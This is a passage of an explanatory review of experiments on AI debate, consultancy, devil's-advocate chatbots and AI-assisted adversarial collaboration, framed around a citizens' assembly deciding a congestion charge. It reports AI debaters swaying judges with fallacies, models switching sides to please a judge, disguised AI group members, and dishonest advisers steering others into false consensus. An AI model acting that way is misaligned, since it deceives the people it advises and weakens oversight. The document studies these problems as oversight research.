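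These experiments don't show that two advocates beat a balanced assistant, because no session included one. The consultant argued for one side, chosen roughly at random, and tried to win. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case, to represent an AI whose training has taught it to sound right to people who can't tell whether it is. In a debate, by contrast, every judge heard somebody argue for the correct answer. Rahman and colleagues therefore compared hearing both cases with hearing one of them at random. A balanced assistant would also present both cases, but it is not known whether it would present them as well as two opponents do.

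### How often a single adviser would need to be right

A consultant that is wrong half the time is a weak baseline for judging debate. Rahman and colleagues don't estimate how reliable a single adviser would have to be to match debate, but their session counts allow a rough calculation.

| The consultant's answer | Judge's first answer | Sessions | Judges right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 89.6% (121) |
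| Right | Wrong | 83 | 74.7% (62) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% (17) |
| Wrong | Right | 140 | 49.3% (69) |

Judges reached the right answer in 183 of 218 sessions (83.9%) when the consultant was right, and in 86 of 230 (37.4%) when it was wrong. If an adviser is right a fraction r of the time, and judges respond to it in the same way, their accuracy should be 83.9r + 37.4(1 − r) per cent. The consultant in the experiment was right in 48.7% of sessions, and the formula gives 60.0% for that value, which matches the observed accuracy. An adviser would have to be right about 70% of the time for judges to match the 70.1% accuracy they reached with debate.

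On a linear estimate, an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would have matched debate. The figure is 74% for mainstream judges and 63% for sceptical ones. Comparing how much judges improved, rather than their final performance, gives 67%. Sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 58% to 83%, and the true range is wider because the same people judged many sessions.

The straight line also assumes that people trust a good adviser no more than a bad one. If they learned that the adviser was usually right, they would probably follow it more often, which helps when it is right and hurts when it is wrong. This might not move the threshold much, because a judge who always adopted the adviser's answer would be exactly as accurate as the adviser, and so would also need one that was right 70% of the time.

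A more serious problem is that these consultants were wrong because they had been told to argue for wrong answers. An adviser that makes honest mistakes will tend to make them on the hardest questions, where judges are least able to notice. It will also argue for its own answer, whereas an assigned consultant sometimes has to argue against the answer it would have given. In experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, a language model persuaded unsure people of falsehoods as easily as of truths. Falsehoods were relatively less persuasive only with people who were already confident of the truth. Honest mistakes might therefore mislead people more often than the 37.4% figure suggests, which would raise the threshold.

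### Advisers that choose their own answer

An ordinary assistant isn't told which answer to defend. Experiments reproduce this with "open consultancy", in which an AI adviser picks an answer and argues for it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compares open consultancy with a debate in which a second AI, the critic, could agree or disagree with the adviser. The problems involved programming and logic, and a weaker AI model judged whether the adviser's answer was correct. The advisers could solve 60% to 74% of the problems on their own.

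Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. Adding a critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of adviser and judge, and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped mostly because judges stopped approving wrong answers. A lone adviser had made them more inclined to agree with it, whether or not it was right. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second independent adviser did not raise the score as much.

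Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just noting them. In one pairing where debate failed, the judge had worked through the problem itself in most of the correct verdicts it reached without a critic, but it did so in less than a third of them once a critic was present. Where debate helped, the critic's first objection produced nearly all of the benefit, and later rebuttals changed almost nothing.

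This suggests a simpler arrangement than two full advocates. The assembly could ask a balanced assistant for an answer, have a separate critic look for mistakes in it once, and then check what the critic finds. Applying the evidence to an assembly is a large step, though, because the judges were AI models and the task was programming, where a counterexample can prove an answer wrong. The 70% threshold doesn't carry over directly either. One of the advisers solved 74% of the programming problems and a critic still improved the judge's verdicts, although the two experiments scored judges differently.

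### People gain more from debate than AI judges do

Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people on ten subjects, such as supersonic aircraft, 3D-printed organs and black holes. Each person chose between two statements, and those in the main debate condition chose again after reading an exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. It did not change significantly with a consultant who argued for an assigned answer (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

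Random guessing would have scored 50%, and the debate group started below that, so part of its gain could have come from people abandoning a mistaken first answer and guessing. Still, debate beat consultancy here with stronger models than in Rahman and colleagues' experiment and on a different subject. Each person also judged only once, so earlier sessions could not have influenced the result.

AI judges had mixed results on the same questions. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (a change that narrowly missed statistical significance), and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues think debate may help most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and the larger models probably had most of the facts already.

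The models' scores before any debate weaken the case for replacing a single assistant with a debate. Gemini 3 Flash chose the right statement 92.9% of the time on its own, whereas 57.6% of people were right after a debate. People would have done far better by asking the model and believing it, provided that it answered honestly. Debate is meant for situations in which people can't count on an honest answer.

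The group experiments are closer to an assembly's situation. When Carro and colleagues combined people's answers by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident people's answers, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. In groups that discussed the question for three to ten minutes after the debate, accuracy did not improve (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after). For questions of fact, an assembly might do just as well to vote as soon as the debate ends.

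### Winning without being right

Rhetorical tactics can also sway a human judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read an AI debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side's speeches contained jargon, padding, logical fallacies or an attempt to lock in the reader's first impression. Verdicts moved 8.6 points toward that side, whether it accused the culprit or an innocent suspect.

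Liu and colleagues kept only altered speeches that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary debaters may have less effect. But training debaters to win would tend to select for whatever sways judges. The study also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never pointed out the new fallacies, as a live one might have. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

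Speaking order may matter even more. Readers were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each story kept the same order throughout, so the two figures come from different pairs of stories, and one pair may have been harder. Carro and colleagues had their debaters speak simultaneously because earlier work had found an advantage for the second speaker. An assembly could do the same, or show half its members the speeches in reverse order.

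### What carries over to questions of value

No judge in these experiments had to decide a question like whether a nurse on night shifts should pay £5 to get to work. Carro and colleagues explain that researchers avoid such questions because the subjects on which people hold the strongest views often have no agreed right answer to score judges' decisions against.

Debate can still help with the factual parts of a moral argument. If the advocate for the charge says that the nurse could take a night bus, the opponent can produce the timetable. Irving and colleagues thought someone could easily believe that debate works for telling cats from dogs but doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They also wondered whether arguments could change people's mistaken moral sentiments. Michael and colleagues warned that debate might behave differently on political and ethical questions.

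Li and colleagues' protocol requires everyone to agree at the start on how the smaller claims add up to the conclusion, such as by counting towns. This is a problem for the theory in a case like a congestion charge, where that is much of what the members disagree about. They may accept that buses will run four minutes faster and that the nurse will pay £5 a shift, and still disagree about which matters more. Neither advocate can resolve this by exposing a lie, because the other hasn't told one.

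Irving and colleagues' game also follows a single line of argument, and an agent that switches to another loses. This is a good way to find a false step, but it doesn't reliably give the members every consideration. Two debaters could correctly settle the bus times question without ever mentioning the nurse. Irving and colleagues suggest that one agent could summarise all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of it, though they aren't sure this works when pieces of evidence can't simply be added together.

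The holiday example is a question of value, and debate works there because the judge's own preferences decide what counts as a good answer. A debate could help a single member of the assembly in the same way, by bringing up a relevant fact, like the missing passport. But 53 members could all follow the same debate perfectly and still have good reasons to vote differently. Mediation tries to find terms the minority could accept, but an agent that needs only a majority to win has no reason to look for them.

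An advocate may also gain more by changing the question than by answering it. Michael and colleagues warn that debaters could lead a judge to accept a framing that produces an answer against the judge's own interests. If the advocate for the charge persuades the members that their task is to decide how to cut traffic, it can answer every question truthfully and they will still give little weight to the nurse's £5.

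## Chatbots that oppose the user or the group

In the debates above, two AI advocates argued with each other while a person listened. An advocate can also argue with the people making the decision, either by disagreeing with one of them in private or by challenging the majority in a group discussion. Someone assigned to do this, whatever they personally think, is called a devil's advocate.

Suppose that after an hour, 40 of the assembly's 53 members favour the congestion charge. A devil's advocate could raise facts that none of the 40 had reason to mention, such as how many night workers have no bus. It could also stop them from settling the matter too soon through what psychologists call "groupthink", when a group's wish to agree overrides its weighing of the alternatives. And it could make dissent easier for the other 13, some of whom may be keeping quiet or even voting with the majority.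 In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth attributes the majority's power to its unanimity, and says that a single challenger frees other people even if the challenger is wrong. A devil's advocate might therefore help the 13 to speak up even if its arguments are bad, though it would need good ones to inform the 40.

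### Real dissenters and assigned ones

Nemeth's experiments tested whether it matters if an opponent is sincere. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a case. Each participant read arguments that seemed to come from other participants, but the researchers had written them all in advance. Two of these supposed participants agreed with the real one that the award should be low. In some sessions, another argued for a high award, either as their own opinion or because the experimenter had asked them to play devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in both cases. Afterwards, the real participants listed their thoughts about the case.

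The devil's advocate mostly led people to think of more support for the view they already held, and did little to make them consider the case from new angles. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, followed this up by measuring the number and quality of the solutions people came up with. Some people knew that the devil's advocate really agreed with the assigned position, some knew that the advocate disagreed with it, and some didn't know the advocate's real opinion. A sincere dissenter did better than all three kinds of devil's advocate.

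The most surprising result is that assigning the role seems to have made the argument less stimulating even when the advocate agreed with the assigned position and the listeners knew it. Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. Presumably this is because nothing they say can change that person's mind.

A devil's advocate may still be useful when a group has no sincere dissenter. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared two ways of arranging disagreement in 25 groups that had to draw up a plan. Some groups used a devil's advocate, who criticises one plan, and others used "dialectical inquiry", which sets a plan against a rival built on opposite assumptions. In the assembly, a devil's advocate would attack the proposed charge, while dialectical inquiry would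 have someone argue for bus lanes instead. The groups with a devil's advocate based their plans on better assumptions but took longer to produce them. With so few groups, this is only weak evidence for preferring a devil's advocate.

AI might solve some of the problems that people have in this role. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that people find it hard to argue convincingly for something they don't believe, and that constantly playing the antagonist can strain their relationships with teammates. A language model can argue fluently for any side and has no such relationships to strain. But fluency wouldn't have helped in Nemeth's compensation experiment, where the devil's advocate and the sincere dissenter used the same words.

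### A chatbot that disagrees with everyone

Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, come close to the comparison an assembly would want, because one of their chatbots was balanced. They asked 83 students whether economic growth helps to protect the environment. Each student then exchanged five to ten rounds of messages with a chatbot built on GPT-3.5, already an old model when the study appeared. The balanced chatbot answered each point with one argument for it and one against it. The opposing chatbot disagreed and gave a reason, and the reinforcing chatbot agreed and gave a reason.

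| Chatbot | Participants | Changed their answer | Trust in the chatbot (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 29 | 31% (9) | 5.49 |
| Opposing | 27 | 59% (16) | 4.56 |
| Reinforcing | 27 | 33% (9) | 5.17 |

The opposing chatbot changed people's answers almost twice as often as the balanced one. The study had so few participants that the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 53 percentage points. The gap between the opposing and reinforcing chatbots was not statistically significant, although the paper's summary of its findings describes it as if it were.

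Oddly, a third of people changed their answer after talking to a chatbot that agreed with everything they said. Moving from yes or no to "not sure" counted as a change, and some people would probably have answered differently the second time without talking to a chatbot. Song and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so they can't say how many. If about 30% would have, the balanced chatbot changed almost nobody's mind and the opposing one changed the minds of roughly a quarter of its users.

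Trust fell only when the one-sided chatbot opposed the user. The trust questions covered, among other things, whether the chatbot's advice seemed objective and free of a hidden agenda. The reinforcing chatbot was just as one-sided as the opposing chatbot, but people trusted it nearly as much as the balanced one.

After using the chatbot, each participant discussed the same question for about ten minutes with a person they thought was another participant. This person was a research assistant following a script, who disagreed at first and then gradually moved toward agreement. The script made the conversations easy to compare, but each one ended only when the two agreed, so the study can't show whether an opposing chatbot makes it easier or harder to agree with a real opponent. Song and colleagues recorded the changes of opinion before this conversation began, so the 59% measures the effect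 of the chatbot, not the discussion.

The chatbots seemed to affect how people talked to their partner. Participants expressed agreement in 49% of their turns after using the reinforcing chatbot, 39% after the balanced one and 31% after the opposing one. Only the difference between the reinforcing and opposing chatbots was statistically significant, and it is less certain than it looks because the test treated 502 turns from 83 people as independent.

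A higher rate of people changing their answers doesn't mean better judgment. The opposing chatbot argued against both those who said yes and those who said no, so it pushed some of them away from the better answer, whichever that was. This might have been worthwhile if those who switched had met an argument new to them, but we can't tell that from the number of switches.

Some participants' comments suggest they did think harder. Those who had talked to the opposing chatbot praised its reasoning more often, and later tended to judge their human partner by the quality of the arguments instead of by friendliness. Others found it pushy or unreliable. If a user came to agree with it, it had to switch sides to keep disagreeing, which makes it hard to take seriously. Song and colleagues suggest using several chatbots that each keep to one viewpoint, which would be an advocate panel.

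### Arguing with an AI about politics

*Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with a much newer model, GPT-5.1, and more divisive subjects, such as postal voting and oil drilling. The 527 participants were American Republicans and Democrats. Most argued with the AI, some for their own view and some against it, while 58 wrote an essay on their own. The AI always took the opposite side from the participant, either as an adversary trying to win or as a collaborator looking for common ground.

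The main outcome was affective polarization, the gap between how favourably people judge those who agree with them on an issue and those who don't. Arguing for one's own view narrowed this gap by 0.34 standard deviations in a debate and by 0.27 in a collaborative discussion, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Compared with arguing against one's own view, arguing for it reduced polarization by 0.21 standard deviations more and moved people 0.20 further toward the other side on the issue itself. These effects are small. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 58% of the people who argued for their own view would have changed more in these directions than the average person who argued against theirs.

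Zhu and colleagues had expected the opposite. In classroom studies, students who argued against their own view became less polarized, perhaps because people are good at persuading themselves. With an AI partner, however, someone who argues against their own view also hears a fluent AI defend what they already believe, which makes the AI something like Song and colleagues' reinforcing chatbot. Just after the conversation, these participants reported understanding the other side less than people who had written the same case as an essay (by 0.53 standard deviations). About 17% of them never managed to argue the assigned side.

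Among people arguing against their own view, a collaborative style reduced polarization by 0.26 standard deviations more than a debate did. The style made little difference for people arguing their own view. An assembly that wanted its members to try out the other side's case would therefore do better with an AI that helps them explore it than with one that tries to beat them.

The comparison with the essays suggests that the opponent itself made a difference. Among people who argued for their own view, those who faced the AI moved 0.43 standard deviations further toward the other side than those who wrote an essay. The AI also reduced polarization by 0.33 standard deviations more, but this difference just missed statistical significance. However, people who argued for their own view with the AI lost some support for democratic norms compared with the essay writers. Nearly half of all participants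 had started with the highest possible score on that measure, so scores had more room to fall than to rise.

The drop in polarization did not carry over to the start of the second session two weeks later. But that session covered different issues, such as the war in Ukraine, so people were judging different opponents. They may still have felt warmer toward those who disagreed with them about postal voting. The conversations also hadn't changed people's positions on issues they didn't discuss.

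In the two weeks between sessions, people who had argued against their own view did become slightly more inclined to see things from other people's perspectives, although neither conversation had this effect at the time. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people remembered their own arguments and forgot the AI's replies. They treat this as a hypothesis for later work, since they hadn't planned the analysis and had only ten essay writers to compare against. A third of the participants had also dropped out by the end of the two weeks.

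Zhu and colleagues didn't include a balanced assistant, so although their results show that the side the AI takes matters, they don't show that an opponent works better than an assistant that sets out both sides.

### Devil's advocates in group discussions

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to put an AI devil's advocate into a group. The researchers formed 120 groups of two or three people, who predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Every group also received a prediction from a separate AI model. The researchers had deliberately trained this model without data on Black defendants with few prior crimes, and its predictions for those defendants were especially unreliable.

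The devil's advocate ran on GPT-3.5 and came in four versions. It challenged either the AI model's prediction or the majority's opinion, and it either asked a few questions at the start or kept responding throughout the discussion. Only the version that challenged the AI model throughout made groups significantly more accurate than groups without one (p = 0.047). With four versions tested, one result this close to the usual 0.05 cut-off could easily be due to chance.

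Even this version did not reliably help with the defendants the AI model had never been trained on, where groups needed the most help. Chiang and colleagues point out that the devil's advocate had the AI model's prediction but no information about the gap in its training data. An assembly that used one AI to challenge its balanced assistant might have the same problem. The challenger can only raise general doubts unless it has separate information about where the assistant is likely to be wrong.

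People in the most accurate groups rated their own performance lower than people in any other condition did. They also rated the usefulness of their teammates' information 3.82 out of 5, compared with 4.41 in groups without a devil's advocate. Chiang and colleagues think the constant argument made people uncomfortable. If so, an organiser who chose between designs by asking members how the discussion went might drop the design that produced the most accurate groups.

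The versions that challenged the majority had no significant effect on accuracy. Discussions with the interactive version were also shorter than those with the interactive version that challenged the AI model. This may be because people lose confidence or feel threatened when someone attacks their own opinion, whereas they can join in an attack on an AI model's opinion. The chatbot's limitations may also have contributed. It sometimes repeated itself until people ignored it, and one participant wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own". A current model would argue much better, so this failure is weak evidence of what one could do now.

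### Cover for the person who disagrees

Most research on AI devil's advocates has used tasks with checkable answers, as *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* points out. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) instead used decisions without a right answer, such as whom to promote to team leader. The researchers put 96 Korean participants into 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The instructions nudged seniors toward the safe option and juniors toward a bolder one. The juniors also believed their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation of them, so they had a reason to keep quiet.

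Every group made one decision without AI and one with it. In the decision with AI, the AI posted a gentle counterargument to the majority's view after every eight messages. In some groups, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it paraphrased and posted as its own ideas. The seniors didn't know about this channel.

| Juniors' average rating (out of 7) | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI counterarguments and paraphrases |
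|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The AI's own counterarguments didn't increase psychological safety, the sense that one can disagree without suffering for it, but they made the juniors feel less marginalised and more satisfied. One junior said it helped not to be the only one who stood out, which is the kind of cover Nemeth described. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) also found that AI counterarguments made people more satisfied, especially the juniors, in 12 groups with the same set-up. This finding may not be independent evidence, because about 12 groups in the larger study received counterarguments alone and the two sets could overlap.

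The paraphrases were meant to protect the juniors further, but they made things worse on all three measures. The seniors often dismissed what the AI posted. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one of them said. A junior loses nothing when seniors ignore a counterargument the AI came up with, but when the idea is the junior's own, the junior has to watch them ignore it and presumably can't defend it very hard without revealing whose it was. Juniors with the private channel wrote somewhat longer messages in the group chat, though the increase wasn't significant under a stricter statistical test.

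The final decision matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. One junior thought it would be better to leave the AI out if the result was going to be the same. Only about a dozen juniors used each version of the AI, and they were all acting out both their roles and the disagreement. A nurse who really will have to pay £5 a shift might be more upset to see her point ignored, or more willing to make it again in her own name.

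People may find opposition harder to take when it seems to come from a teammate. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) had 905 people discuss a problem in groups of three for ten minutes. In some groups, one or two of the members were AI systems with names like Kevin and Stuart. Participants were not told this, and few could tell. Contrarian AI members reduced people's psychological safety and the quality of the discussion, while supportive ones improved the discussion and left safety unchanged. Lee and colleagues' participants knew that the counterarguments came from an AI, and that study did not find these harms. The studies also differed in their tasks and the AI's tone, so disclosure may not explain the different results. Even so, a group has little to gain from disguising an AI devil's advocate as a human member.

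### Whether an AI advocate can mean it

Mill wanted people to hear opposing arguments from those who believe them and do their utmost for them. A language model can argue forcefully for a position, but it is less clear whether it can believe one. One modest test is whether a model leans toward one side and argues better for it.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tried this with four models on moral dilemmas and questions of opinion. They asked each model every question five times and then reworded it. They kept the 145 of 300 questions on which all four models answered consistently, and treated those answers as the models' prior beliefs. The models then debated each other on both sides of each question, with another AI model as judge.

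All four models won more often when they argued for the side they leaned toward. But when a different AI judge compared individual arguments by the same model on the same question, it usually preferred those that went against the model's leaning. It rated them clearer and more relevant, and found that they cited more evidence and engaged more with the opponent. This could mean models work harder when they argue against their leanings, as a person might.

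The judge's own leanings may explain why the models' favoured sides won. The judge chose the same side of a question in about 85% of repeated debates, whoever was arguing, so the arguments often made little difference. Models trained on similar material are likely to lean the same way, and if the judge and debaters did, each debater would win more often on its preferred side without being more convincing. Carro and colleagues used no human judges, so their results don't show that an assembly's AI advocate should argue for the side it leans toward. The comparison of individual arguments even suggests the opposite.

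The models also readily abandoned their leanings. Before some of the debates, Carro and colleagues described a judge who was likely to disagree with the model, then let it choose a side. The models often chose the judge's side, but they rarely departed from their earlier answers when no judge was described. Mill valued believers partly because they will tell an audience what it doesn't want to hear. An advocate that changes sides to suit its audience is closer to a sycophantic chatbot, even if it gives the same answer five times in a row when no audience is described.

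Whether listeners believe a dissenter is sincere may matter more than whether the dissenter is. In Nemeth's compensation experiment, there was no real sincere dissenter, and the researchers had written the arguments in advance. People thought harder because they believed someone held the opposing view. An AI could in principle have the same effect, but only on people who took it for a sincere opponent. A hidden advocate could deceive people into believing this. An open advocate with an assigned side is in the same position as Nemeth's devil's advocates.

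The organisers could try to get around this by looking for one model that already leans toward the charge and another that leans against it, and telling the members so. Nemeth's results are discouraging here too, since people got less from a devil's advocate than from a sincere dissenter even when they knew the advocate agreed with the assigned position. But her participants thought they were dealing with people, and they might react differently to an AI. None of the chatbot experiments above compared an AI that people thought was sincere with one they knew had been assigned its side.

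An AI doesn't need to be sincere to supply a missing fact or to make a lone dissenter feel less alone. The assembly could use it for those purposes and leave the rest to people who mean what they say. For example, the shopkeeper could practise against an opposing chatbot the evening before, much as Song and colleagues' participants did, and then argue against the charge in person. Lee and colleagues' results are a reason not to let the AI present the shopkeeper's argument as its own, but the researchers didn't test an AI that says whose argument it is passing on.

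## Adversarial collaboration between opposed AIs

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together until they have jointly written down what they disagree about and what evidence would settle it. A debate, by contrast, ends when a judge picks a winner, and a devil's advocate finishes once the group has heard the objection. Psychologists developed adversarial collaboration for feuding scientists, and AI researchers have begun to borrow from it.

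### A dispute about a bank teller

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) set out the procedure in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* after trying it on a dispute of their own. They presented it as new, but acknowledged in their *Erratum* (2001) that Edwin Locke had already used a similar method with two other opponents, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez.

The dispute concerned Linda, a fictional philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination and has joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. In earlier experiments, most people had rated Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Daniel Kahneman thought people were judging how closely Linda resembled a stereotype. Ralph Hertwig thought the mistake would disappear if researchers asked how many of 100 people like Linda fit each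 description, provided the wording was clear. Clear wording was needed because the "and" in "bank tellers and feminists" can mean both groups added together, as in "we invited friends and colleagues".

Hertwig and Kahneman looked for a test on which their predictions would differ, and settled on the clearer wording "bank tellers and are feminists". Hertwig predicted that this wording would eliminate the mistake, and Kahneman predicted that it would not. Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter and collected the data.

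The protocol they recommend to others goes further. Each side says in advance which results would change its mind and how it would interpret unexpected results, and the arbiter records the answers. Each side may propose one more experiment after the first, because people tend to think of better tests once they have seen a result they dislike. Everyone then publishes one joint article, with separate discussions if the two sides still disagree. The arbiter controls the data, and can publish with one side if the other pulls out.

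In the experiments, separate groups of students estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fit one of these descriptions.

| Experiment | "Bank tellers" | "Bank tellers and feminists" | "Bank tellers and are feminists" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: with one unrelated category to judge as well | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2: nothing else to judge (Hertwig's proposal) | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 3: with five other categories to rank and judge (Kahneman's proposal) | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

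With the clearer wording, people made the mistake when they had other categories to compare and avoided it when they didn't, which nobody had predicted. Hertwig accepted that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the mistake, and Kahneman accepted that people sometimes don't rely on the stereotype. They still disagreed about why the comparison mattered. A later replication, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021), found the mistake again with Linda and no support for Hertwig's explanation, so the evidence now favoured Kahneman's side more than it had in the joint article.

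### Why opponents seldom change their minds

For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 of these projects. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Nobody said the results favoured their opponent, and five complained that their opponent hadn't changed their views enough.

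Some of this may be stubbornness, but often the results didn't call for a change of mind. Some were inconclusive, and others showed that each side was right under different conditions. One arbiter thought both sides had exaggerated beforehand. The need for a shared test can also weaken the test. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from a collaboration between rival theories of consciousness, warns that researchers may settle on an experiment that is peripheral to the theories, just so that every theory predicts something. If a theory fails such a test, its supporters may not have to give up much.

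The survey covered only people whose adversarial collaborations had been published or were nearly finished, and scholars who expect to lose may never agree to join one. Still, 27 of the 29 respondents said they would do another, and most rated the research above their usual work.

### Finding the disagreement without ending it

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes opponents who learned a lot about their disagreement but did not resolve most of it. The institute brought together 22 people for two months in 2023. The "concerned" participants, experts in the field, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly forecasters with strong records on other subjects, put it at 0.12%.

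The two groups looked for "cruxes", questions that would have an answer by 2030 and whose answers would change people's forecasts the most. The Forecasting Research Institute illustrates the scoring with an imaginary participant, Eve, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3%. If Eve would still say 3% after a cyberattack had killed or injured at least 100 people, the question of whether such an attack will happen scores zero for her.

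Neither group moved far toward the other. The gap between them was about 20 percentage points, and the participants expected one of the best cruxes to close it by only about one point. But when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of severe harms, the concerned group put the probability at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon the harm would come and how bad it would be, rather than whether AI was dangerous.

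Later events haven't shown which side to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 short-term predictions from an earlier tournament on AI and other global risks, and found that experts and skilled forecasters had been about equally accurate. Both groups had underestimated AI progress.

An assembly might benefit more from a result like this than the forecasters did. If its members learn that they disagree mainly about how soon a congestion charge would hurt shops, they can approve the charge and set a date to review it.

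### AI advisers that can concede

AI can help with an adversarial collaboration without taking part as an opponent. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used language models to organise two camps' claims about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display, and to draft experiments. The researchers then refined and ran the experiments, and the camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged. The researchers did not compare this with a collaboration run without AI, so the language models may not have caused the convergence.

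Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, made AI models the opponents. Their alternative to debate, Disagreement Resolution, borrows from mediation, in which a third party helps opponents reach agreement themselves. It works as follows:

1. Two AI advisers answer a question separately and give their reasons.
2. Each reads the other's answer and lists every specific conflict between them, such as a different number or an unstated assumption. For each conflict, it says which side has the stronger argument.
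3. Each keeps its answer or adopts the other's, explains what it has changed, and rates its confidence.
4. They repeat this for up to five rounds or until they agree.
5. A judge reads their final positions and chooses an answer. The judge can reject an answer that both advisers support.

The researchers tested this on 620 difficult, mostly graduate-level multiple-choice questions where exactly one of the two advisers had started with the right answer. The judges were weaker AI models, not people.

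| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Judge without help | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after two advisers argue separately | 57.0% |
| Judge after Disagreement Resolution | 62.1% |
| The stronger adviser's first answer, with no judge | 64.6% |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of advisers, judge and question set, but accepting the stronger adviser's first answer would have worked slightly better still. That option is only open to someone who knows which adviser is stronger. Jiang and colleagues also ran a version in which each adviser started out right about half the time. In that version, judges were right about 59% of the time with Disagreement Resolution and 42% with debate, averaged across the 12 combinations. Trusting either adviser alone would have given about 50%, so Disagreement Resolution did help judges tell right answers from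 wrong ones.

Debate looks unusually weak here, since choosing at random between the advisers' first answers would also have been right half the time. The judges were small models, and with stronger judges debate was ahead by about three points. People in earlier debate experiments also gained more from debate than AI judges did, so the gap might not be the same in a human assembly.

The judge had little influence on the result. The advisers reached agreement in 607 of 619 completed discussions, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of those 607. The danger is that both advisers settle on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap". On the hardest set of questions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 did this so often that judges were right only about 38% of the time. The advisers' reported confidence was a poor warning, because it was often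 high when they were wrong.

Human opponents rarely concede, but some AI models concede too readily. When GPT-4o changed its answer, it switched to its partner's answer 86% of the time, and more than a third of its changes were from the right answer to the wrong one.

This matters more if one adviser is dishonest. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and state that debate and Disagreement Resolution are "similarly vulnerable" to a dishonest model. They didn't test that claim, and debate might be safer because an honest opponent keeps objecting until the end, so the judge at least hears the objection. In Disagreement Resolution, a dishonest adviser that never gives way may talk an honest one into agreeing, and the judge sees a consensus.

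### Agents that negotiate for people

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested AI agents that each represent a person, rather than an answer to a question as the advisers above did. Each agent interviews its person about the policy, then joins a discussion with other people's agents, where each agent sends one message per round. A neutral AI called the Policy Writer drafts a policy and revises it after each round. People contribute only at the start, whereas participants using the Habermas Machine write both the opinions and the criticisms from which it drafts group statements.

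In the first experiment, groups of agents representing simulated people wrote rules for governing AI "swarms", large numbers of AI agents working together. To test how well the agents had represented them, the simulated people each named the rule they most wanted and then looked for it in two finished policies. They found it in 90% of their own groups' policies and 69% of other groups' policies. The 21-point difference is a better measure of representation than the 90%, because many rules were popular across groups. For example, 916 of the 1,000 policies required human approval for some kind of action.

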